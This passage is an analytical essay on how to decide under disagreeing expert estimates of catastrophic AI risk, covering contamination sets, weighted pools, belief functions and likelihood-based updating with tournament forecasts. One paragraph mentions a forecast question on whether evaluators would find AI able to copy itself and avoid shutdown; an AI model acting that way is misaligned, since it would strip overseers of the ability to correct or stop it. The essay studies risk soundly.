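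Although wrongly dropping the estimate loses nearly four times as much as wrongly keeping it, keeping it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 5/(5 + 19) chance of being right, or about 21%. If the precaution meant a loss of 4 units instead of 6, the threshold would be 12.5%. Suppose the estimate has passed both checks, so it is 98% likely to be considered, and considered outliers are right one time in six. It then has about a 16% chance of being right, so the decision-maker should keep it when weighing the 4-unit precaution and drop it when weighing the 6-unit one. But nobody knows how often considered outliers are right, and a person who did know could average over the possibilities and would have little need for a prior set.

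Dropping an optimistic estimate that is right can also do more harm than keeping one that is wrong. In the first section's example of a drastic scheme to cool the planet, the maxmin rule rejects the scheme with the full panel but accepts it when the four lowest estimates are removed. If the true probability of runaway warming is 0.1%, accepting the scheme is about 51 units worse than doing nothing. If it is 50%, rejecting the scheme is about 25 units worse than accepting it.

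### Whoever names the largest number

Critics can reply that this reasoning lets whoever gives the highest estimate decide. Under the maxmin rule, an expert who wants the precaution only has to say 13%, and sceptics cannot offset that with lower estimates. Asking again does not solve the problem, because a determined advocate will repeat the figure and write a competent rationale for it.

Writers on existential risk call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone describes a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply doesn't address inflated probabilities, and saying 50% takes no more effort than saying one in a billion. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* says that before such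 a claim sways anyone, its supporters should be able to defend a lower bound on the probability, and someone should look for other hypotheses with similar or greater expected harm. An advocate who says 50% would then have to explain why the figure could not reasonably be below, say, 12%. But a decision-maker who applied this standard strictly would act only on risks with a well-supported minimum probability, and an unprecedented danger may not have one until it is too late.

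A more practical test is to ask outliers what they would expect to see before 2030 if they were right. In the follow-up project, one of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimates, and the concerned participants said its absence would lower theirs. An expert who makes such a prediction can still exaggerate, but may eventually lose credibility if the prediction proves wrong.

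Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the outlier. One sceptic in the project thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". If the precaution cost 0.4 units instead of 6, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.8%. Five of the original eight estimates exceed that, and the decision-maker could drop the two highest without changing the decision.

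## Building a neighbourhood around a pooled estimate

A decision-maker can pool all the experts' estimates and allow for error by using a prior set that contains the pooled probability and others near it. This avoids having to judge individual experts and choose which to keep, but the decision-maker has to define "near". For rare catastrophes, that definition can matter more than the experts' estimates.

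### Mixing in an unknown probability

The best-known neighbourhood is the epsilon-contamination set, which contains every probability of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the base probability, here the pool. Q can be any probability, and ε is a share between 0 and 1 that the decision-maker chooses. The formula comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it for measurements that mostly follow a known pattern but include a small share of gross errors. Huber assumed that the statistician knows this share, which is reasonable for an instrument with a long history of readings. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applied the formula to prior probabilities, where ε is how much error the analyst thinks the base prior could contain.

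Suppose the pooled probability of a catastrophe is p. The mixture's probability is lowest when Q assigns the catastrophe probability 0 and highest when Q assigns it probability 1, so the lower probability is (1 − ε)p and the upper probability is (1 − ε)p + ε. The eight-estimate panel's median is 2%, so with ε = 0.1 the set around it runs from 1.8% to 11.8%.

The maxmin rule ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) gives the general formula for this value, which is (1 − ε) times the act's expected utility under P, plus ε times the utility of its worst possible outcome. For the precaution from the first section, which costs 6 units and halves a loss of 100, the pool's expected losses are 2 without it and 7 with it. The worst outcomes are losses of 100 and 56. With ε = 0.1, the highest expected losses are 0.9 ×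 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 without the precaution and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 56 = 11.9 with it, so the decision-maker narrowly declines it. Raising ε to 0.103 reverses the decision.

Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments has the same structure, with ε as the chance that the argument is flawed and Q as the chance of catastrophe if it is. Contamination allows any value of Q, so with ε = 0.1 the upper probability for the panel's lowest estimate is 10%, compared with 0.21% under the value of Q guessed in the previous section.

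### When ε outweighs the experts

The upper probability is never lower than ε, however low the pooled estimate is. With ε = 0.1, a pool of 0.01% gives a set from 0.009% to just over 10%. Reducing the pool from 2% to 0.01%, a factor of 200, therefore lowers the upper probability only from 11.8% to about 10%. To justify the precaution, ε has to exceed 0.102 when the pool is 2% and 0.12 when the pool is 0.01%. The decision depends almost entirely on ε, which the experts didn't supply.

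Any precaution that is worth taking at a probability of 9% would pass this test for every catastrophe anyone can describe, including those that all the experts consider practically impossible. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive catastrophes, each with a pooled probability of 0.01%. Each has an upper probability of about 10%, but the upper probability that any of them happens is only about 10.1%, because the probabilities Q assigns to them can't add up to more than 1. Someone who assessed a precaution against each catastrophe separately would take all ten, each time assuming that Q assigned probability 1 to that particular catastrophe.

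Berger and Berliner also consider restricted versions, in which either Q must be symmetric with a single peak or the whole mixture must have a single peak. For a quantity such as sea-level rise, these conditions can stop Q from putting all its weight on one remote value. They don't help with extinction, because it is a yes-or-no event and its probability is a single number with no shape to restrict.

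Other neighbourhoods behave differently near zero. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares several that each depend on a base probability and one number, δ, which plays the role of ε. The table applies four of them to the panel with δ = 0.1.

| Neighbourhood | What it allows | Pool of 2% | Pool of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Mixing in a 10% share of any probability | 1.8% to 11.8% | 0.009% to 10% |
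| Total variation | Moving any event's probability by up to 10 percentage points | 0 to 12% | 0 to 10% |
| Pari-mutuel | Multiplying any event's probability by up to 1.1 | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 0.011% |
| Constant odds ratio | Multiplying or dividing the odds by up to 1.11 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 0.009% to 0.011% |

The pari-mutuel model comes from betting on horses. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) explains that multiplying a probability by 1 + δ gives a more credible price for selling a bet. The model's lower probability of catastrophe is zero here because multiplying the 98% chance of no catastrophe by the same factor gives an upper probability of 100%.

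Miranda and colleagues conclude that contamination seems the best model overall because it is mathematically simple, although they add that this depends on which property matters. They compare the size of the sets, the number of corners they have and some technical properties of the lower probabilities. The constant odds ratio gives the smallest sets but has the worst mathematical properties. For a single yes-or-no event, each of these sets is just a range between two numbers, so simplicity is a weak reason to accept contamination when it handles small probabilities so badly.

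### Contaminating only with the experts' opinions

The decision-maker can keep the contamination formula but restrict Q to the range of the experts' estimates, which is 0.01% to 50% for the panel. With ε = 0.1, the upper probability is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, and the lower probability stays at about 1.8%.

The minimum for the upper probability is now ε times the highest estimate, so it falls when the experts agree that a risk is tiny. If a panel's estimates ran from 0.001% to 0.1% with a median of 0.01%, the upper probability would be 0.019%.

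This version is a compromise between pooling the estimates and keeping them apart. When ε is 0, the set contains only the pooled estimate, and when ε is 1, it covers the panel's full range. Values in between limit the most worried expert's influence. With a pooled estimate of 2% and ε = 0.1, even an expert who said 100% could raise the upper probability only to 11.8%, so nobody could obtain the precaution just by naming a larger number. With the panel's actual maximum of 50%, ε would have to exceed 0.21 before the maxmin rule recommended the precaution.

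The choice of pool still matters. Around the mean of 10.1%, the same ε gives an upper probability of 14.1%, and the decision-maker takes the precaution.

Restricting Q assumes that the right answer lies within the range of the experts' opinions. If all eight experts had said 0.01%, the set would contain only that number, however large ε was. The restricted set therefore doesn't protect against an error that the whole panel shares, although such protection is one of the main reasons for wanting a margin around the pool.

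### Limiting the error in the odds

Another way to respect small probabilities is to assume that the pool is wrong by at most some factor. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, defines the constant odds ratio set by comparing pairs of events. Under every probability Q in the set, and for any events A and B,

Q(A)/Q(B) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(A)/P(B)

If A is the catastrophe and B is its absence, this limits how far the odds of catastrophe can fall, and swapping A and B limits how far they can rise. Letting the odds change by up to a factor of 5 in either direction corresponds to δ = 0.8.

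The panel's median of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204. Dividing the odds by 5 gives a lower probability of about 0.4%, and multiplying them by 5 gives an upper probability of 9.3%. A pooled estimate of 0.01% would give a range from 0.002% to 0.05%, so the experts' estimate still determines roughly where the set lies.

The method assumes that the decision-maker knows how wrong a pool can be. A factor of 5 is narrow for this panel, because the set contains only three of the eight estimates, 1%, 3% and 6%. Including the 50% estimate would require a factor of 49, and including the 0.01% estimate a factor of 204. The precaution becomes worth taking at a factor of 6.7, so someone who thought the pool could be wrong by a factor of 10 would take it. Nobody can tell from the panel's estimates whether 5 or 10 is right.

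Using the same factor for every risk may allow for too little error in very small estimates, whereas contamination allows for too much. In Ord and colleagues' example, a possible flaw in the argument can make a one-in-a-billion estimate a thousand times too low, but a pooled estimate of 10% can't be too low by that much. A fixed factor also leaves a pooled probability of zero at zero.

A measure of statistical distance offers a middle option. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, use statistical divergences, such as the relative entropy in Cooke's calibration formula, to penalise probabilities that are far from a base probability. A decision-maker could also use relative entropy to set a fixed boundary for the neighbourhood. Suppose each kind of neighbourhood is just large enough for a pool of 2% to reach the precaution's threshold of 12%. For a pool of 0.01%, the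 contamination set would then reach 10.2%, the relative-entropy set about 2.6% and the odds-ratio set 0.07%. A decision-maker who chooses a neighbourhood because its answer looks right, as the middle figure perhaps does, already has an opinion about the risk.

### Limiting how far the weights can stray

Hansen and Sargent separate the problem of not knowing how much weight to give each of several models from the fear that all the models are wrong. The margins above mainly address the second problem. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, address the first by letting the weights in a linear pool vary around equal weights.

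For a panel of eight, equal weights are 1/8 each. Their set contains every linear pool whose weights w₁ to w₈ satisfy

√[(w₁ − 1/8)² + … + (w₈ − 1/8)²] ≤ b

The weights must add up to 1, and none can be negative. When b is 0, only the equally weighted mean remains. When b reaches its maximum of √(7/8), or about 0.94, any expert can receive all the weight, so the set covers the panel's full range.

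The pooled probability can differ from the mean estimate by up to b times the square root of the sum of the estimates' squared distances from the mean, as long as no weight reaches zero. For the eight-estimate panel, that square root is 46.2 percentage points. With b = 0.1, the set extends 4.6 points on either side of the 10.1% mean, from about 5.4% to 14.7%. At the upper end, the expert who said 50% has 21% of the weight.

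The limit b also caps the influence of any group. Athanassoglou and Bosetti show that the most weight a group of k experts out of N can receive is

k/N + bk√[(N − k)/(kN)]

or 1, if the formula gives more than that. With eight experts and b = 0.1, no individual can have more than 22% and no pair more than 37%. They see this as a safeguard against outliers that doesn't require excluding anyone.

They applied the method to 14 European experts' forecasts of the cost of solar power in 2030. They had interviewed 16, but two gave answers that broke the rules of probability. Although the experts disagreed widely, the results still indicated that doubling the European Union's research spending on solar energy was likely to bring significant rewards. A 50% increase was likely to be worse than either doubling the spending or leaving it unchanged.

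The panel's decision is less robust. With equal weights, the decision-maker rejects the precaution, but under the maxmin rule she accepts it once b exceeds 0.042. At that point, the most worried expert's weight has risen only from 12.5% to about 16%. Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest that people who reject maxmin reasoning can still use the method as a sensitivity test. If small changes in b change the decision, equal weights are not a safe default, and the experts' weights need more thought. The panel's decision fails this test, so the decision-maker still has to judge individual experts.

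Athanassoglou and Bosetti's own rule is less pessimistic than maxmin because it takes a weighted average of an act's worst and best expected utilities. With b = 0.1, a decision-maker would take the precaution only if the worst case had at least 71% of the weight. Athanassoglou and Bosetti accept that neither this weight nor b has an objectively correct value, and recommend trying a range of values for each.

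The method also assumes that the truth may well lie between the experts' opinions. In a footnote, Athanassoglou and Bosetti describe two experts, one who thinks the water in a container is freezing and one who thinks it is boiling. If one of them must be right, a small b produces a set in which the water is always tepid. For two experts, they recommend raising b to about 0.71, which allows the set to include each opinion on its own, or using a different method. Similarly, the eight-estimate panel's set, from 5.4% to 14.7%, contains only one of the eight estimates, 6%, while five are lower and two are higher.

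As with trimming, the result depends on who was invited. If the eight sceptics from the trimming example joined the panel, all saying 0.1%, the mean would fall to 5.1% and the upper probability with b = 0.1 would fall to 10.1%. The decision-maker would then decline the precaution. The same b also lets one expert's weight exceed an equal share by a larger factor on a larger panel. With b = 0.1, one expert can have 11% of the weight on a panel of 100, which is 11 times an equal share, but less than twice an equal share on a panel of eight.

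### Reading ε as unreliability

The most natural interpretation of ε is the chance that the source of an estimate is unreliable. This interpretation comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. A source divides a total of 1 into a share for the catastrophe happening, a share against it and an uncommitted share. The first share is the "belief" in the catastrophe, and the first and uncommitted shares together are its "plausibility".

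*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) explains how belief function theory handles doubtful sources through discounting, an operation that Glenn Shafer proposed and Philippe Smets later derived from a model in which a source is either reliable or not. The listener adopts the source's opinion if the source is reliable, and otherwise ignores it and is left knowing nothing. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) writes the result as a weighted sum of the source's opinion and complete ignorance. If the pooled estimate is 2% and has a 10% chance of being unreliable, 1.8% of the weight goes to catastrophe, 88.2% goes to no catastrophe and 10% is uncommitted. The belief in catastrophe is then 1.8% and its plausibility is 11.8%, the same limits as in the contamination set.

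This gives ε a meaning, but it relies on the extreme assumption that an unreliable source's opinion contains no information at all. An expert whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three is neither reliable nor unreliable in this sense. A decision-maker who learned that the whole panel was worthless would also still have some background knowledge, so a probability of 100% would not seem as acceptable as 1%.

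Discounting also has a perverse effect when the decision-maker applies it to individual members of a prior set. Distrusting the expert who said 50% reduces that person's influence in a pool, but in a set, a 10% discount turns the estimate into a range from 45% to 55%, which raises the upper probability. With a 60% discount, the most optimistic expert's estimate of 0.01% becomes a range that reaches 60%, so this expert determines the upper probability.

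The same thing happens when a decision-maker widens a whole set. *Distorting Lower Probabilities Using Common Distortion Models* extends contamination to lower probabilities that seem too precise. If the decision-maker trims two estimates from each end of the panel and then contaminates the remaining set with ε = 0.1, the upper probability rises from 6% to 15.4%, and they again accept the precaution under the maxmin rule.

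### Why track records can't set ε

A calibration score is a p-value, not the probability that an expert's quantiles are accurate, so it can't supply the chance that the expert is unreliable. If an analyst set ε to one minus the score, even the best possible score on ten seed questions, 0.83, would give an ε of 0.17, and every catastrophe would have an upper probability above 17%. If Cleo answered thirty seed questions as well as she answered ten, her ε would rise from 0.61 to 0.97.

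Researchers in Dempster–Shafer theory have better methods, but these need cases with known answers. Mercier and colleagues describe a method that chooses the discount to minimise the squared error between a source's opinions and the truth, after splitting the uncommitted share equally between the possible outcomes. In their example, two sensors each classified four objects as aeroplanes, helicopters or rockets, and the best discounts were 66% and 52%. They warn that four objects are too few for such results to mean much.

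For catastrophes, the method would fail even with plenty of cases. Suppose an expert gave each of 100 possible disasters a 2% chance and none of them happened. Any discount would move the forecasts towards 50%, further from what happened, so the best discount would be zero and the method would use the forecasts unchanged. The best discount would also be zero for experts who had said 0.01% or 20%, so the method could not distinguish between the panel's members.

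Mercier and colleagues' own contribution is to let an expert's reliability depend on which answer is true, as when a physician recognises some diseases better than others. This fits existential risk well, because an expert might be fully reliable when no catastrophe is coming but have a 50% chance of being unreliable when one is. If that expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, the belief in catastrophe stays at 2% but its plausibility rises to 51%. Nobody can check the 50% figure, because no such catastrophe has happened.

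*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) mentions treating a source as less reliable the more it conflicts with the others, a method that needs no known answers. For a panel of experts, this is close to trimming, since it penalises people for disagreeing. It also assumes the majority is right.

### Asking experts how much they don't know

Experts could also supply ε themselves. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes describing AI risk with three numbers: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Their three numbers for rolling a star are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the belief is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. If they had to give a single probability, they might say 1/3, based on the sides they had seen, which would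 hide that half the die is unknown.

An analyst can also add ignorance that the expert has not stated. In Lohn's example, an expert gives an event a 20% probability and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst then assigns 0.06 to the event, 0.24 to its not happening and leaves 0.7 unassigned. This is contamination with ε = 0.7, and the event's plausibility is 76%. If the expert had said 0.01%, the plausibility would still be about 70%.

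The analyst must also choose how to combine several experts, and this choice affects the upper bound. Lohn considers two independent experts who say 15% and 20%. Dempster's rule multiplies their shares, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. If neither expert admits any ignorance, belief and plausibility are both 4.2%, lower than either expert's estimate, because both also give strong evidence against a catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the analyst first treats each expert as 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%.

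Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming and warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound a probability when experts contradict each other. A decision-maker therefore can't simply use them as the lower and upper probabilities of a prior set.

The three numbers are more useful for finding out what experts disagree about. Lohn takes the sceptical and concerned groups from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, which gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, and shows that both could be 0.05% certain of a catastrophe if the sceptics were 50% ignorant and the concerned group 99.8% ignorant. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has asked them.

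But if a decision-maker used these numbers as a prior set, the disagreement would not change the precaution. The plausibility of a catastrophe would be just over 50% for the sceptics and almost 100% for the concerned group, both far above 12%. Lohn expects that admitting ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and more aggressive policy. Under the maxmin rule, the same would happen with any danger that experts admit they don't understand, even if they have no evidence for it.

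## Dropping priors that fit the evidence badly

A decision-maker can use later events to narrow the set, instead of judging the experts or choosing a margin. Every prior assigns some probability to what later happens. If one prior gave the actual events a very low probability and another gave them a fairly high one, that is a reason to prefer the second. The decision-maker can drop priors that gave the events a much lower probability than the others did.

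### Three ways to update a set

In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2021) imagines a saver, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay the same or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth.

| Expert | Grow | Same | Shrink | Chance given to "no growth" | Chance of shrinking after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 33% | 8% | 42% | 20% |
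| Second | 17% | 67% | 17% | 83% | 20% |
| Third | 8% | 33% | 58% | 92% | 64% |

Kate could keep all three experts and apply Bayes' rule to each, which gives the last column. This is full Bayesian updating, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about preference. Kate would use the news to revise each expert's probabilities but not to judge the experts, so she would trust the first one as much as before.

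Maximum-likelihood updating, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied axioms in 1993, is the opposite extreme. Kate keeps only the third expert's prior, because it gave the news the highest probability, 92%. She drops the second expert's prior, even though it gave the news a probability of 83%.

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) gives a rule in between. The decision-maker picks a number α between 0 and 1 and keeps a prior if the probability it gave to the evidence (its likelihood) is at least α times the highest likelihood in the set. With α = 0.5, Kate drops the first expert, whose likelihood is 45% of the best, and keeps the second, at 91%. Dropping the first expert doesn't narrow the range for a shrinking economy, which is still 20% to 64%, because the second expert also ends up at 20%.

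The threshold α is related to a significance level but differs from it. When each prior is a single value of one unknown quantity and there are plenty of data, the rule matches a standard likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of −2 ln α. For α = 0.05, the critical value is 5.99, which gives a significance level of about 1.4%. The conventional 5% level would need an α of about 0.15.

Epstein and Schneider had no axioms for their rule and defended it as a plausible description of how people reason. Kovach later provided axioms. The most important one requires that if Kate still listens to one expert, she also listens to anyone who gave the news a higher probability. The axioms don't determine how large α should be, and Kovach lets it vary with the evidence, so Kate can be slower to drop experts when the news comes from a doubtful source.

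An intermediate α can produce a preference that neither extreme produces. In another of Kovach's examples, Kate bets on the colour of a ball from an urn and learns that it isn't yellow. If she keeps every prior, the chance of red lies between 25% and 75%, and if she keeps only the best-fitting one, it is 50%. Either way she is indifferent between betting on red and on blue. With α = 0.5 the range is 30% to 75%, so red has the better worst case and she prefers it. An analyst therefore can't test a decision by trying only the two extreme rules.

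### The tournament's forecasts of AI progress

The XPT provides real data for such a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

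| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, each group's likelihood would be the product of its four probabilities, about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' likelihood would be about 1.5% of the experts', so a threshold of α = 0.05 would drop the superforecasters.

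But the results were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised all the scores. If the four results carry only as much information as one question, the fair likelihood ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. The superforecasters then have 35% of the best likelihood and pass easily.

The superforecasters stay in the set if the questions are equivalent to at most 2.9 independent ones. Survey statisticians count n questions with an equal correlation r as n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent questions. By this formula, a correlation of only 0.13 would keep the superforecasters in the set, and the true correlation is surely higher.

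Epstein and Schneider's rule can take account of this doubt because they test each prior together with an interpretation of the data. A decision-maker might consider one interpretation in which the results are independent and another in which they are so closely linked that any AI capable of olympiad gold would also achieve the other three. If the results are linked, the probability of all four is that of the gold medal, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts with linked results have the highest likelihood. The superforecasters with linked results reach 27% of that likelihood, and both combinations that assume independence fall below 3% of it. The test then discards the assumption of independence and keeps both groups.

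Under a likelihood threshold, the result also depends on whether the set contains only the two groups' priors or every weighted average of them, because some averages pass even when one group's prior fails. The maxmin rule alone gives the same result either way. Take the groups' medians for extinction from any cause, 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, and suppose the AI results don't change either figure. If the results are independent and α = 0.05, an average with just 3.5% of its weight on the experts passes. Bayes' rule then raises that weight to 70%, which makes the lower probability of extinction 4.5%. It would be 6% if the set contained only the two priors and the superforecasters' were dropped.

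Since the threshold is relative, the outcome also depends on who else is in the set. Suppose an enthusiast had given each of the four results a 90% chance. If the results are independent, the enthusiast's likelihood is 66%, about 330 times the experts', so α = 0.05 now drops both groups. If a "result" means a score at least as high as the real one, the enthusiast could have reached this likelihood by expecting far more progress than occurred. If every member of a set had predicted equally badly, the test would drop nobody.

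Treating each group as one prior is also a simplification. Some superforecasters presumably expected faster progress than some experts did, and a test applied to whole groups would drop them because of their colleagues' forecasts.

### Choosing other questions

The superforecasters did better on the tournament's climate questions because they were less over-optimistic. For green hydrogen, their median was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, against an actual $7.50. To turn those medians into likelihoods, an analyst needs to know how uncertain each group was. If both had a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.3, the superforecasters' 90% interval would be about $2.75 to $7.37, and the likelihood ratio would be 5.9 in their favour. Adding this question to the four on AI would cut the ratio in the experts' favour from 65 to 11, and the superforecasters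 would pass at α = 0.05 even if all the results were independent.

For carbon captured from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. With a standard deviation of 1 on the same kind of scale, the ratio is 10.8, again in favor of the superforecasters. The two climate questions together give them a factor of 64, which nearly cancels the experts' 65. These factors depend on the assumed spreads, particularly for carbon capture, where the outcome is far in the tail of both distributions.

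An analyst who used only the AI questions would drop the superforecasters, one who used only the climate questions would drop the experts, and one who used all six would keep both. Even with all six questions, maximum-likelihood updating would drop the superforecasters because they were behind by about 2%.

Suppose a precaution halves a loss of 100 units and costs 2 units, so it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 4%. If the set includes both groups' estimates of the probability of extinction, the upper probability is 6% and the maxmin rule recommends the precaution. If the experts are removed because of their answers to the climate questions, such as the one on the price of hydrogen, the upper probability falls to 1% and the rule recommends against the precaution.

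The order of the evidence can also matter. Kovach shows that if a decision-maker applies the test after each piece of news and never readmits a discarded prior, early news can influence her later beliefs too much. Here, if the climate results came first, the experts would be dropped before AI won its gold medal. Epstein and Schneider avoid this by repeating the test on the whole record each time, so a prior that failed last year can return. Anyone who uses a threshold should do the same and keep the discarded estimates on file.

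### From AI progress to extinction

Even a test on AI questions alone would leave a gap, because the four results bear on how fast AI improves and not on how dangerous fast improvement is. For an expert who considers only two speeds of progress, the probability of extinction is

P(fast) × P(extinction | fast) + P(slow) × P(extinction | slow)

Benchmark scores are evidence about P(fast). Four invented forecasters show what happens to the rest:

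| Forecaster | Chance of fast progress | Extinction if fast | Extinction if slow | Overall | After learning that progress is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 20% | 2% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Ben | 60% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| Cleo | 2% | 20% | 2% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Dan | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Once progress turns out to be fast, a threshold of 0.05 drops Cleo and Dan, who gave that outcome a probability of 2%, and keeps Ada and Ben, who gave it 60%. But the range after updating is 0.2% to 20% with or without Cleo and Dan, because Bayes' rule has already corrected their mistake about speed. The remaining disagreement, a factor of 100, is between Ada and Ben, who predicted progress equally well.

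The same difficulty arises in econometrics. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig study how strongly labour supply responds to wages. Data on employment and wages show how the two move together, but many combinations of supply and demand would produce the same movements. More data can improve beliefs about the pattern in the data but not beliefs about which combination produced it, which are "unrevisable". Giacomini and colleagues therefore put their neighbourhood of alternative priors around the unrevisable part only. A decision-maker who wants a margin for error about AI could likewise put it around the probability of extinction given fast progress, which no benchmark can help estimate.

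Hill's *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) starts from the maxim that, when new information arrives, people should keep the conditional beliefs they are most confident in and give up the others. This is useful to someone who is sure of a conditional belief, but the conditional beliefs about extinction are the ones in dispute.

An analyst needs each expert's conditional probabilities to use the AI results, but most surveys ask only for the overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, however, gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. In a smaller pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI sped up in various ways.

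Conditional probabilities are enough to update each expert, but the analyst needs a joint model to decide whether Ada or Ben is right. In that model, being wrong about speed must count against a person's view of the danger. Such a link is plausible because the sceptics in the institute's follow-up project started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which could support both low forecasts of progress and low estimates of risk.

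A simple version shows how strong the link must be. Suppose there are two views of speed, fast and slow, and two views of the consequences, dangerous and safe. With probability c, they stand or fall together, so that "dangerous" is right exactly when "fast" is. Otherwise they have nothing to do with each other, and either view of speed is equally likely to be right. If c is 0.5, evidence that favours "fast" by a factor of 65 favours "dangerous" by a factor of only 2.9. However strong the evidence about speed becomes, the factor for danger can never exceed

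(1 + c)/(1 − c)

which is 3 when c is 0.5. To reach the factor of 20 at which α = 0.05 drops a prior, c would have to exceed 0.9. Nobody has evidence for so tight a link, and a decision-maker who uses AI benchmarks to drop low estimates of extinction is assuming one.

### What survival shows

A few years without a catastrophe hardly favour low estimates over high ones, as the section on seed questions explained, so a likelihood threshold keeps both. If an expert spread a 50% risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of four safe years was

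0.5^(4/78) ≈ 96.5%

compared with almost 100% for an expert who said 0.01%. An expert who had said 99% would still have given four safe years a 79% chance. To fail at α = 0.05 by now, someone would have had to put the risk above 53% a year. If an expert expects most of the danger to come after 2030, as many who worry about AI might, the safe years so far count for even less.

A further problem is that nobody could have recorded the other outcome. One response is to ask how likely survival is given that someone is there to observe it. That probability is 100% under every prior, so survival is no evidence at all. Another response is to treat survival as an ordinary prediction that a person made in 2022 and can check in 2026. On that view, survival favours the low estimate by a factor of 1.04. The disagreement hardly matters for a set of priors, since a factor of 1 or 1.04 is too small to justify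 dropping any expert.

Whether to assume first that observers exist matters much more for long records. If natural disasters had a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the likelihood of surviving 10,000 years would be about 0.005%. A threshold would certainly drop this claim if it were treated as an ordinary prediction, but someone who first assumes that observers exist would keep it. The problem mostly disappears for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, because nearly everybody would be there to record them.

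### The person or the old estimate

The XPT's likelihoods are all for forecasts that people made in 2022, and many forecasters have since changed their minds. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel to repeat its forecast, made nine months earlier, of how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

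On one question, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts, with a median date of 2028 rather than 2030 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Not all of these forecasters took part in the XPT, so the figures don't prove that those who forecast slow progress in the tournament have changed their views. But a decision-maker who dropped superforecasters as a group because they forecast slow progress in 2022 could be removing some of the faster forecasts in 2026.

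The date of a test can also change who looks wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has AI research becoming automated during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. A test that month would have counted against them for expecting progress to be too fast. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had barely moved since.

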